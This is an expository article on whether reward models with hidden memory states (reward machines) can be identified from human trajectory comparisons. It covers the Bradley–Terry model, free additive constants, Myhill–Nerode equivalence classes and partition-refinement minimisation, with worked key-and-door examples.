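# Identifying reward models with hidden memory states from trajectory comparisons

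## What is a reward model with hidden memory, and what would it mean to identify it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number for each step of the agent's behaviour. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable formula for it, so researchers infer it from people's judgments of what the agent did. The function they obtain is a reward model. Most reward models score each step on its own. In a reward model with hidden memory, the reward for an event can also depend on earlier events, through a finite summary of the past that nobody observes. Identifying such a model means working out from the judgments what that summary records and how much reward each event gets given its contents.

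### Rewards that depend on the past

The standard description of an agent's world is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A trajectory is the resulting record of states and actions. A reward is Markov when it depends only on the latest transition (the state, the action and the next state), so two histories that end in the same transition earn the same reward at that step.

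Whether a reward is Markov depends partly on what the state records. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated task in which an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The state recorded only the agent's position, so the same position in the treasure zone earned reward on some trajectories and not on others. Adding "has the key" to the state would have made the reward Markov again. This fix is not always available. The missing information may be a feature of the world that the person judging the trajectories can see but the state omits, or it may be in the person, whose mood or memory of earlier steps affects their response to later ones.

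Reward machines are a compact way to write down rewards of this kind. They work on events, the few happenings in a trajectory that matter for the task. A labelling function turns each transition into an event, and a whole trajectory then yields an event sequence, a finite string that automata theory calls a word. The letters w and v stand for words. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the example of delivering coffee to an office, which takes two memory states. In the first state the agent earns nothing, and getting the coffee moves the machine to the second, where delivery earns a reward. Their general definition lets several events happen at once and lets each memory state output a whole reward function. The leaner form that Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, use has one event per step and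 pays a number for it. It consists of

- a finite set U of memory states,
- a start state u₀ in U,
- a rule δ, where δ(u, e) is the memory state that follows when event e happens in state u,
- a rule ρ, where ρ(u, e) is the reward for event e in state u.

On a word e₁e₂…eₙ the machine begins in u₀, pays ρ(u₀, e₁), moves to u₁ = δ(u₀, e₁), pays ρ(u₁, e₂), and carries on to the end. The return of the word is the undiscounted sum of these payments:

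$$G(e_1 e_2 \dots e_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(u_{i-1},e_i),\qquad u_i=\delta(u_{i-1},e_i).$$

A machine with a single memory state has no memory, since each event gives the same reward whenever it happens. With more states, the reward need not be Markov in the environment's state, but Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it is Markov in the pair of environment state and memory state. The memory states often mark progress. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for instance, each one encodes how far the agent has advanced toward the goal. More generally, a memory state can represent anything about the past that changes the reward for a later event.

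### A key and a door

Suppose an agent can pick up a key (event k) or reach a door (event d). Reaching the door gives a reward of 1 if the agent holds a key, and opening the door uses up the key. Everything else gives a reward of 0, including picking up a second key while still holding the first. Two memory states, holding a key and not holding one, are enough to determine the reward for each event.

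| Memory state | Event k | Event d |
|---|---|---|
| A (no key; start) | pays 0, moves to B | pays 0, stays in A |
| B (key held) | pays 0, stays in B | pays 1, moves to A |

On the word kd, the machine starts in A, gives a reward of 0 for the key and moves to B, then gives a reward of 1 for the door and returns to A, so G(kd) = 1. On dk, it gives a reward of 0 for the door while in A, then 0 for the key, so G(dk) = 0.

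No memoryless reward can reproduce these two numbers. If k always gives reward r(k) and d always gives r(d), then kd and dk both return r(k) + r(d). Whatever the values of r(k) and r(d), this sum differs from at least one of the two numbers by at least one half. The same problem arises with longer words that contain the same events in a different order. For example, kdkd opens the door twice and returns 2, while kkdd returns 1.

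Early and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the return of whole trajectories in their treasure task, then measured the mean squared error on trajectories the networks had not seen. A network that scored each step separately had an error of 7.76, while three networks that carried a hidden state from step to step had errors between 0.36 and 0.49.

If the agent could carry up to three keys and use one per door, the machine would need four states, one for each number of keys the agent could be holding. With no limit on the number of keys, no finite number of states would be enough, and Toro Icarte and colleagues give unbounded counting as an example of something reward machines cannot express.

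### When a person only compares

Much of the work on learning reward machines assumes that the agent sees its reward at every step. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), for example, the method records each event and its reward as the agent acts, and revises the machine whenever it conflicts with the record. Comparisons give far less information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched two short video clips of an agent and said which was better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The agent never saw a reward. The method trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and in some domains people found comparing easier than giving a numerical score.

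In the reward machine version of this setting, a learner knows the two words w and v that a pair of trajectories produced and which trajectory the person preferred. It does not observe the reward for any event or the memory state at any step, and it does not know how many memory states there are.

To connect judgments with returns one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired contests and which also underlies chess ratings. It sets the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another equal to the difference of their returns:

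$$P(w \succ v)=\frac{e^{G(w)}}{e^{G(w)}+e^{G(v)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(w)-G(v))}}.$$

In the key-and-door example, G(kd) − G(dk) = 1, so the probability of preferring kd, the trajectory that opens the door, is e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. Any memoryless reward gives kd and dk equal returns, which makes that probability 1/2.

The formula contains a choice of scale. We could model a more careless judge by dividing the difference in returns by a number larger than 1, but shrinking all the rewards has the same effect on the probabilities (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*). With the scale fixed at 1, one unit of reward is the difference in returns that produces 73% agreement.

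There are reasons to doubt that people judge this way. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which would lower 0.73 to about 0.71. Knox and colleagues question whether people add up rewards at all. They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. In a grid world with human judges, their regret model predicted preferences better than the model based on summed rewards. In the key-and-door example, the one-event words k and d both return 0, so the Bradley–Terry model on returns predicts a tie, but a person who thinks ahead may well prefer the trajectory that ends with a key in hand. Results that rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption therefore apply to judges who score what happened and ignore what it leads to.

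Most preference learning under this assumption has used a reward without memory. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still describes the standard method as fitting a reward for each state and action to comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the four preceding observations, and they noted in a footnote that it could in general depend on the whole history. A short window would handle k and d as they stand, because the last event before the door shows whether the agent holds a key. But any fixed window fails if there is a long enough uneventful walk between key and door, because the steps in the window then look the same whether or not the agent picked up a key at the start.

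### What "identifiable" means

Knox and colleagues treat identifiability as a property of the preference model, the rule that turns returns into judgments. A preference model is identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of its own judgments contains enough information to infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. One can require a stronger or weaker equivalence than this, and with hidden memory one must also specify which pairs the person can compare. A definition therefore needs a class of machines, a set of pairs of words, and a notion of equivalence. Machines in the class are identifiable up to that equivalence if any two that give the same preference probability on every pair in the set are equivalent.

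As people judge the same pair over and over, the share who prefer kd approaches the true probability. With unlimited judgments of every pair in the set, the learner would know the exact probability for each one. Identifiability is the question of what those probabilities determine about the reward model.

Suppose a person doesn't care about opening doors but subtracts 1 each time the agent picks up a key after having been at a door. The rival machine that describes this person also has two memory states, "no door yet" and "door reached". It returns 0 for kd and −1 for dk, so the difference is 1, as under the key-and-door machine. If people only ever compare kd with dk, both machines predict that they will prefer kd 73% of the time, and even a million judgments cannot distinguish the two. Comparing kd with dd can distinguish them, because the key-and-door machine predicts 73% for kd and the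 rival predicts 50%.

Two equally identifiable machines can require very different amounts of data to learn. With 100 judgments of a pair, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.05, so a share of 0.73 is clearly distinguishable from 0.50. If the door's reward were 0.1 instead of 1, the share would be 0.525, and it would take about 1,600 judgments for that to be two standard errors from 0.50.

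A fitting method can also fail when the data contain enough information to identify the reward model. On the treasure task, Early and colleagues trained several networks with memory on the same scored trajectories. The network that predicted total returns best, with an error of 0.36, was barely better than the memoryless network at identifying which steps had earned the reward (an error of 0.010 against 0.011). Another network with memory reduced that second error to 0.001. The labels were computer-generated returns, not human comparisons, so these results don't show how hard comparisons are to fit. They do show that a poor result from one method is weak evidence that the information is missing.

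### Two ambiguities that do no harm

Two machines are return-equivalent if every word has the same return under both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such machines give the same judgment probabilities for every pair, so no amount of data can distinguish them. In the diagrams below, k/0 on an arrow means that event k gives reward 0 and moves the machine along the arrow. A loop represents an event that leaves the memory state unchanged.

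```
ORIGINAL
             --- k/0 --->
start > [A]                [B]
             <-- d/1 ----
loops:  d/0                k/0


NAMES SWAPPED
             --- k/0 --->
start > [B]                [A]
             <-- d/1 ----
loops:  d/0                k/0


"KEY HELD" SPLIT IN TWO
             --- k/0 --->          --- k/0 --->
start > [A]                [B1]                 [B2]
             <-- d/1 ----
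             <------------- d/1 ---------------
loops:  d/0                                     k/0
```

In the split machine, B1 means "picked up one key" and B2 means "picked up another while still holding the first". The door gives a reward of 1 in either state, so the distinction never affects a return. Replacing B1 and B2 with one state is called merging, and changing the names A and B is called renaming. If the memory follows fixed rules, merging and renaming are the only ambiguities, provided people compare enough of the right trajectories. The ambiguity is larger when the memory changes at random, as do the internal states that *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) attributes to human judges.

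Both kinds occur in practice. Shehab and colleagues, who infer a machine from an agent's behavior, fix one label in advance to rule out some of the solutions that differ only by a permutation. Redundant splits appear in trained networks. When Early and colleagues plotted the hidden states that their best network had learned on the treasure task, the states with the key were separate from the states without it, and each group was divided again by which of two places the agent had started from, although the starting place did not affect the reward.

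### Why the states matter

People want the states partly so that they can read the model, since a return-equivalent machine of any size, or an opaque network that fit, would be enough to predict the next judgment. The two-state table above shows that the person cares about opening doors with keys, and someone who disagrees can point to the entry that is wrong. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, list interpretable models of preference among the uses of learning machines from comparisons. But the otherwise harmless ambiguities can mislead someone reading the model. Anyone who assumed that every cluster in the treasure network represented something the person values would have concluded that the person cares where the agent starts.

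The other reason to identify the model is to use it in a new environment. There are more than a million words of length 20 over the events k and d, too many for people to judge one by one, but the two-state table gives the return of each. The table also lets an agent track the memory state, which it needs because the sensible move in an unfamiliar corridor depends on whether that state is A or B. However, a learned model may be wrong about words that the old environment never produced, because, as Xu and colleagues observe, several machines can agree on every event sequence an environment permits and differ on the rest. If an agent in one building can never find a second key before using the first, a machine in which a second key cancels the first would fit every judgment from that building. In a building where the agent can pick up two keys in a row, that machine would give the word kkd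 a return of 0, when the true return is 1.

The recovered states may not include everything an agent would want to remember. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a world in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in and gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie. The paper shows three machines that give the same rewards. The smallest predicts every reward correctly but does not help the agent remember where the cookie might be. The largest tracks whether a cookie exists and, once the agent has looked, which room it is in. Comparisons that depend only on returns cannot favour the largest machine, because its extra states track the world without changing what the person rewards.

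## What do trajectory comparisons reveal about returns?

In the key-and-door example, the returns of kd and dk gave a 73% chance that a person prefers kd. A learner has to reason in the opposite direction, from the share of people who prefer kd back to the returns. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring w divided by the probability of preferring v equals e^G(w) divided by e^G(v). Taking logarithms gives

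$$\ln\frac{P(w\succ v)}{P(v\succ w)}=G(w)-G(v).$$

In the example, ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, the reward for opening the door. A share of 0.5 means equal returns, and a share of 0.88 means a difference of about 2. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that the function from return differences to probabilities is one-to-one, so the exact probabilities determine the differences. This holds for a reward machine with any number of memory states, and would hold even for a score that no finite machine could compute.

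People sometimes answer that two clips are equally good, or that they cannot choose between them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow both answers. In the extended model, the ratio between the probabilities of the two clear preferences still equals e raised to the difference in returns, so the formula above still holds if the learner ignores the other answers. When the person has several objectives, the formula gives the difference in the sum of the objectives.

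### Chains of comparisons

If people compare w with v and v with u, the learner can add G(w) − G(v) and G(v) − G(u) to get G(w) − G(u) without a direct comparison. Longer chains work the same way, so the learner can find the difference between any two returns in a linked group. The comparisons don't determine the returns themselves, because adding the same constant to every return in the group leaves the differences unchanged. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when a reward model is fitted to exact choice probabilities, its returns differ from the true ones by one common constant on trajectories linked by chains of comparisons. Their guarantee does not extend to trajectories outside the comparisons.

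Each group of trajectories that no comparison links to the others has its own unknown additive constant. Suppose people compare only kd with dk and kdkd with kkdd. The learner finds that kd returns 1 more than dk and that kdkd returns 1 more than kkdd, but it cannot tell whether opening the door twice is better than opening it once. A single comparison of kdkd with kd would link the groups and settle this.

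Chains also let us check the Bradley–Terry assumption. If people prefer w to v 73% of the time and v to u 73% of the time, they should prefer w to u 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no assignment of returns fits all three percentages. But long chains are a poor way to estimate returns from limited data. With 100 judgments of a closely matched pair, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2. Over a chain of 25 such pairs, the standard error of the total is about 1, as large as the reward for the door.

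### Trajectories of equal length

Much of the research compares only trajectories of the same length. Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths, the preference data in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) contain only pairs of equal length, and according to *SP3O* (2026) most existing work has the same restriction. The words of each length then form a separate group with its own free constant.

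For a machine with one memory state, these constants have to follow a pattern. Adding c to the reward for every event adds c × n to the return of every word of length n, so a single unknown number determines all of them. A machine with memory can count events, which allows much more. It could give a bonus of 5 for the third event, whatever that event is, and no comparison of equal-length words would reveal the bonus. (Counting takes extra memory states, so the free constants also affect how many states the learner needs.)

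Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but it can change the best behavior if the agent can choose how long a trajectory lasts. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward does not change any comparison between trajectories of equal length, but the agent now gains 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. In their grid worlds where episodes could end early, models based on summed rewards performed catastrophically unless the researchers added a workaround.

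One remedy is to include the empty word, ε, in the comparisons. It contains no events, so its return is 0 under every machine, and comparing w with ε reveals G(w). Suppose that each event in the key-and-door example also carries a time penalty of 1. Then kd returns −1 and dk returns −2. People still prefer kd to dk 73% of the time, but they prefer kd to ε only 27% of the time, down from 73% without the penalty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that their strongest theorem leaves so little ambiguity partly because of comparisons with empty trajectories.

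In practice the empty word might be a clip in which nothing happens, but this works only if uneventful steps earn no reward. If each step carries a time penalty, the clip's return is unknown, like that of any other clip.

If people compare one fixed reference word v with each of the other words, whatever their lengths, all the words form a single group and only G(v) remains unknown. This takes n − 1 comparisons for n words and avoids long chains of them. If the learner already knows G(v), perhaps because v is a task with an agreed price, it can compute every return.

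### An unknown level of noise

The formula so far assumes a scale of 1. More generally, the log-odds equal β(G(w) − G(v)), where the scale β is positive and larger for more consistent judges. If β is unknown, comparisons reveal only this product. Comparing with the empty word doesn't help, because β multiplies that difference too. Skalse and colleagues take β as given, so their theorems about noisy comparisons don't include an unknown scale.

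The ratio of two differences in return doesn't depend on β. If the log-odds are 1 for one pair and 0.5 for another, the first difference is twice the second for any judge who follows the model. A common positive scale also doesn't affect which behaviour is best. But if different judges label different groups of words, each group could have its own scale, and the learner should not add differences across groups until both judges have compared at least one of the same pairs, with unequal returns.

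### Answers without noise

A judge who always chooses the trajectory with the higher return reveals less than one who sometimes makes mistakes, because the choices show only which return is higher, however often the comparison is repeated.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which this makes it impossible to tell which action is best. A safe action earns 0, and a risky action leads with equal probability to a win worth 11 or a loss of 10. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win were worth 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. In both cases, a judge without noise ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss. With Bradley–Terry noise and β = 1, the learner could in principle distinguish the two cases, but only with a great deal of data. People would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000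 judgments if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9.

The order of returns alone can also fail to reveal memory. Suppose that the first a is worth 1, each later a is worth 0.5, and b is worth nothing. The machine needs two memory states, "no a yet" and "a seen", because the reward for a depends on the state. But a one-state machine that gives 1 for every a ranks trajectories by undiscounted return in the same order, since both machines' returns increase with the number of a's.

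| Word | One-state return | Two-state return |
|---|---|---|
| ε, b, bb | 0 | 0 |
| a, ab, ba | 1 | 1 |
| aa, aab | 2 | 1.5 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 |

A word containing n a's returns n under the one-state machine. Under the two-state machine it returns (n + 1)/2 if n is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Both returns depend only on n and increase with it, so the machines rank words of all lengths in the same order, with the same ties. Even unlimited noiseless comparisons, including comparisons with the empty word, could not show that the person values later a's less than the first.

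In other cases, comparisons do reveal memory. Any strict preference between two words that contain the same events in a different order, such as kd over dk, rules out a one-state machine. This test doesn't reveal memory in the example with a's and b's, because preferences there depend only on the number of a's.

A third event c, always worth 0.75, can help. The person prefers a to c, since 1 is more than 0.75, but prefers ac to aa, since 1.75 is more than 1.5. No memoryless reward can produce this reversal, because under such a reward, if a is worth more than c, it is still worth more after another a.

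A person could also compare gambles. Skalse and colleagues prove, for memoryless rewards, that noiseless preferences between probability distributions over trajectories determine the returns up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. In the example, we could offer a choice between a guaranteed *a* and a coin flip between *aa* and nothing. Both options have an average return of 1 under the one-state machine, but the coin flip averages only 0.75 under the two-state machine, so a judge with diminishing returns would choose the guaranteed *a*.

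### Detecting memory from choice probabilities

With Bradley–Terry noise, the two machines are easy to separate. Under both, the probability of preferring a to b is 0.73, since the returns differ by 1. For aa against ab, the one-state machine gives a return difference of 1 and a probability of 0.73, while the two-state machine gives a difference of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. With about 150 judgments of each pair, the gap between 0.73 and 0.62 is two standard errors.

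More consistent judges make this harder. If β were 10, the two-state machine would predict 0.993 for aa against ab and 0.99995 for a against b. By the same calculation, it would take about 600 judgments of each pair to tell the two probabilities apart.

This test does not require the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose only that the probability of preferring w to v is F(G(w) − G(v)) for some unknown function F, which statisticians call a link function. Under any one-state machine that gives r(a) for a and r(b) for b,

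$$G(aa)-G(ab)=2r(a)-\bigl(r(a)+r(b)\bigr)=r(a)-r(b)=G(a)-G(b).$$

The first *a* appears in both words and cancels out, so the two probabilities are equal under a one-state machine, whatever F is. If they differ, either the person's reward has memory or their choices don't depend on the difference in returns. For the test to detect memory, F must be strictly increasing, so that a difference of 0.5 gives a lower probability than a difference of 1. A noiseless judge fails this condition because F is 1 for every positive difference.

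Christiano and colleagues assumed judges who answer at random 10% of the time, and such judges satisfy this condition. They would prefer a to b 71% of the time and aa to ab 61%. A learner who did not know about the random answers would slightly misestimate the sizes of the rewards, but would still conclude that the value of a depends on what came before.

### What the published theorems cover

The strongest published results are for rewards without memory. Skalse and colleagues assume that the reward is Markov and that the learner knows β and the discount rate, which gives later rewards less weight. They prove that the choice probabilities for all possible trajectory fragments determine the reward for every transition that can occur. If the comparisons cover only complete trajectories from the starting states, the probabilities determine returns up to a constant but leave some freedom in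 how reward is divided among the steps.

The theorem about fragments doesn't carry over to hidden memory because it assumes that each fragment has one return, regardless of what came before. A clip that shows only an agent reaching a door has a return of 1 if the agent picked up a key before the clip began and 0 if it did not. The identification argument still works for trajectories that begin at the start of the episode, where the machine is in u₀, but researchers often cut clips from the middle.

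Short trajectories cause a related problem. Knox and colleagues show that comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount rate. This affects the training of language models, where a whole response usually counts as one step. Single-step comparisons also cannot reveal hidden memory, because the return of a one-event word depends only on the rewards in the start state. This is why comparing a with b could not separate the two machines.

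Other results assume that the return is a weighted sum of known features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show that with p features per step, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover all the weights. For a one-state machine, the features can be the number of times each event occurs. With events a and b, comparing the three words ε, a and b is enough to determine the returns of all longer words. Words of equal length are never well chosen in this sense, because their event counts have the same sum. Adding a constant to the reward for every event then changes all their returns by the same amount, which comparisons cannot detect. Drago and colleagues, who use a fixed number of steps, likewise describe a single reward as identifiable up to a shift.

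If the true reward has memory, a learner that assumes one state can fit ε, a and b perfectly and still be wrong about aa. In the example, it would predict a return of 2 for aa instead of 1.5. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption doesn't hold here.

The linear results apply if the memory states and the rule δ are already known. The return is then a weighted sum of the number of times each event e occurs in each state u, with the rewards ρ(u, e) as weights. The two-state machine has four such weights, so five words are enough: ε, a, b, aa and ab. The last two determine the rewards for a and b after the first a. The linear results don't show how to find the states or δ from the comparisons.

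Lang and colleagues assume that each state has a reward and, unlike Kausik and colleagues, that the judge's internal state doesn't change. Their result that choice probabilities determine returns up to a constant doesn't rely on the first assumption, but a second result does. It concerns judges who see only part of what happened and estimate the return from their beliefs about the rest. In one example, an agent can install a software package or skip it, and the log shows nothing both when the default installation succeeds and when the agent skips it. Judgments of such a log reveal only an average of the two returns, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each case is.

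Even so, Lang and colleagues show that a learner who knows those beliefs can recover the returns up to a constant in this example. The only other change to the returns that leaves every judgment the same cannot be written as a sum of rewards for individual states, so their assumption rules it out. A reward that depends on the history could produce this change, so if the learner allows such rewards, the same judgments no longer determine the returns.

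## Why can the memory states be recovered only up to renaming and merging?

Suppose the learner knows the return of every word from the start state, with no free constants left over. It then has an infinite list of numbers, such as 0 for k, 1 for kd, 0 for dk and 2 for kdkd. The list doesn't include the judge's memory states, so to build a machine from it, the learner has to work out which histories leave the memory in the same state.

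The returns of the histories themselves are a poor guide. The words k and d both return 0, but a door reached after k pays 1 and a door reached after d pays nothing. Conversely, kd returns 1 and ε returns 0, yet in both cases the agent has no key and every later event will earn the same. What distinguishes two histories is how much a continuation adds. After the history w, a continuation v adds G(wv) − G(w) to the return. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation adds the same amount after one as after the other:

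$$w\sim w' \iff G(wv)-G(w)=G(w'v)-G(w')\ \text{ for every word } v.$$

| History w | G(w) | Added by d | Added by kd | Added by dkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| kd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| k | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| kk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A single continuation can prove that two histories are not equivalent, as d does here for ε and k. Proving that two histories are equivalent takes more than the table's three continuations, since there are infinitely many.

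### A theorem from the 1950s

Automata theorists have used equivalences of this kind since the 1950s, when engineers wanted to design circuits with memory that had as few states as possible. George Mealy's *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) built on work by D. A. Huffman and E. F. Moore and gave formal procedures for reducing the number of states in a circuit. In a Moore machine the output depends only on the current state, while in a Mealy machine it depends on the state and the incoming event. A reward machine is a Mealy machine whose outputs are rewards, as Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*.

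John Myhill and Anil Nerode then characterized the sets of words that a machine with finite memory can recognize. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), published Myhill's theorem and simplified a theorem from Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). They considered machines that accept or reject each word, so each machine accepts some set of words U. In Nerode's theorem, two words x and y are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the words xz and yz are both in U or both outside it. A finite machine that accepts exactly U exists if and only if this relation sorts the words into finitely many classes. Rabin and Scott add, crediting Nerode, that the number of classes is the smallest number of states such a machine can have.

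Myhill's relation is stricter because it also lets any word come before x and y. In the key-and-door example, it separates ε from d, because if the agent already has a key, ε leaves the key in its hand and d uses it up. This gives three classes (the empty word, words ending in k and words ending in d), although two memory states are enough. Rabin and Scott prefer Nerode's relation because Myhill's can have as many as r to the power r classes for a machine with r states.

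Nerode's relation needs one change before it applies to returns, because a return is a running total. If we compared G(wv) with G(w'v) directly, the words ε, kd, kdkd and so on would all fall into separate classes, because their returns are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and no finite machine could have enough states. We therefore subtract the return so far and compare G(wv) − G(w) with G(w'v) − G(w'). Hsiung and colleagues don't need the subtraction because their teacher ranks two sequences by the output of each one's final state, which is not a total.

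### From histories to a machine

The classes of equivalent histories can serve as memory states, but only if an event always leads from one class to one class. Suppose w and w' are equivalent and the event e happens after each of them. For any continuation v,

$$G(wev)-G(we)=\bigl[G(wev)-G(w)\bigr]-\bigl[G(we)-G(w)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is what the continuation ev adds after w, and the second is what e adds after w. Both amounts are the same after w', so we and w'e are equivalent too. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) calls an equivalence with this property a right congruence.

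Now write [w] for the class that contains w, and define a machine as follows:

- its memory states are the classes,
- its start state is [ε],
- the event e moves it from [w] to [we],
- the reward for e in [w] is G(we) − G(w).

The move and the reward don't depend on which word we pick from a class. We have just checked this for the move. The reward is the amount that the one-event continuation e adds, which is the same for all words in the class. In the key-and-door example there are two classes, [ε] and [k]. The reward for the door in [k] is G(kd) − G(k) = 1, and the move leads to [kd] = [ε].

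Along a word e₁e₂…eₙ the machine pays

$$\bigl[G(e_1)-G(\varepsilon)\bigr]+\bigl[G(e_1e_2)-G(e_1)\bigr]+\dots+\bigl[G(e_1\dots e_n)-G(e_1\dots e_{n-1})\bigr].$$

Everything cancels except G(e₁…eₙ) − G(ε), and G(ε) is 0, so the machine gives every word its correct return. The same calculation shows that the learner can find the unobserved reward for each event by subtracting the return of the word just before that event from the return of the word that ends with it. Two return-equivalent machines therefore give the same reward at every step of every word.

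Could some other machine do the job with fewer states? Take any machine M with the same returns, and suppose that w and w' lead M to the same state u. Whatever M pays along a continuation from u, it pays after both histories, so w and w' are equivalent. This means that all the words that reach u lie in a single class, and we can say that u belongs to that class. Every class contains at least one word, and that word leads M to some state, so every class has at least one state of M belonging to it. M must therefore have at least as many states as there are classes. (This step relies on each word leading to exactly one state, which is no longer true when the memory changes at random.)

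By the same argument, no finite machine can handle an unlimited number of keys. The continuation ddd adds 2 after two keys and 3 after three. A long enough run of d's separates any two different numbers of keys in this way, so there are infinitely many classes.

M may have more states than there are classes, for two reasons. Some states may be unreachable, meaning that no word leads to them from the start. Deleting these doesn't change any return. Several of the remaining states may also belong to the same class. If u is one of the remaining states and w is a word that reaches it, then M's reward for e in u is G(we) − G(w), and e moves M to a state in [we]. This reward and the class of the next state depend only on the class of u. States in the same class therefore give the same rewards and move to states of the same classes, so we can merge them. After merging, M has one state per class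 and the same rewards and moves as the class machine, so the two can differ only in the names of their states.

If M is minimal, it has exactly as many states as there are classes. There are no states to delete or merge, so M is the class machine with its states renamed. Any two minimal machines with the same returns are both renamings of the class machine, and therefore of each other. The returns thus determine the minimal machine up to the names of its states.

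We can also tell whether a machine is minimal without searching for a smaller one. It is minimal if every state can be reached by some word and no two states give the same rewards along every continuation, because each class then has exactly one state. No equivalent machine is smaller, even one with a different layout. *A Formalisation of Finite Automata using Hereditarily Finite Sets* (2015), a computer-checked development of the theory for yes/no machines, describes this step as tricky and proves it by matching the states of such a machine one to one with the Myhill–Nerode classes.

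### Finding the states to merge

The proof sorts infinitely many histories by infinitely many continuations, so the sorting can't be carried out directly. For a machine that is already written down, there is a finite procedure called partition refinement, which *On level-transitivity and exponential growth* (2016) gives for Mealy machines. The procedure first groups states that give the same output, here the reward, for every event. In each later round, two states stay together only if every event moves them to states that shared a group in the round before.

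The key-and-door machine with the state "key held" split in two has these rewards and moves:

| Memory state | Reward for k | Reward for d | k leads to | d leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B1 | A |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | B2 | A |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | B2 | A |

The reward rows are (0, 0) for A and (0, 1) for both B1 and B2, so the first groups are {A} and {B1, B2}. The event k leads to B2 from both B1 and B2, and d leads to A from both. Since B1 and B2 have the same successors, the procedure stops with two groups. If we call the second group B, the merged machine is the two-state machine we began with.

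In this example, the rewards alone gave the right answer. Suppose instead that the door does nothing until the agent has two keys, and that opening it uses up both.

| Memory state | Reward for k | Reward for d | k leads to | d leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No keys | 0 | 0 | One key | No keys |
| One key | 0 | 0 | Two keys | One key |
| Two keys | 0 | 1 | Two keys | No keys |

"No keys" and "One key" have the same reward row, so they start in the same group. But k moves "No keys" to a state inside that group and moves "One key" to "Two keys", which is outside it. The first round of refinement therefore separates them, and none of the three states are merged. The continuation kd tells them apart because it adds 0 when the agent has no keys and 1 when it has one. Each round in effect compares states on continuations one event longer than the round before.

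The procedure ends because each round that changes anything adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states. Once a round changes nothing, no later round will, since it would apply the same test to the same groups. If the reward rows put all the states in one group, the machine has no memory and merges into one state. Otherwise there are at least two groups at the start, so in a machine with n states, at most n − 2 rounds can split a group. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) gives the same bound for yes/no machines.

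It may seem more natural to work in the other direction, starting with separate states and merging two whenever their rewards and successors are identical. That method can get stuck. Take two copies of the key-and-door machine, with states A and B in one copy and A′ and B′ in the other, and let opening the door move the agent to the other copy:

| Memory state | k | d |
|---|---|---|
| A | pays 0, moves to B | pays 0, stays in A |
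| B | pays 0, stays in B | pays 1, moves to A′ |
| A′ | pays 0, moves to B′ | pays 0, stays in A′ |
| B′ | pays 0, stays in B′ | pays 1, moves to A |

This machine tracks whether the agent has opened the door an even or an odd number of times, which never affects the reward. We can't merge A with A′ before merging B with B′, because k leads to B from one and to B′ from the other, and we can't merge B with B′ before merging A with A′. Refinement avoids this circularity by starting with the groups {A, A′} and {B, B′}. Every event takes both members of a group to the same group, so refinement stops with two states.

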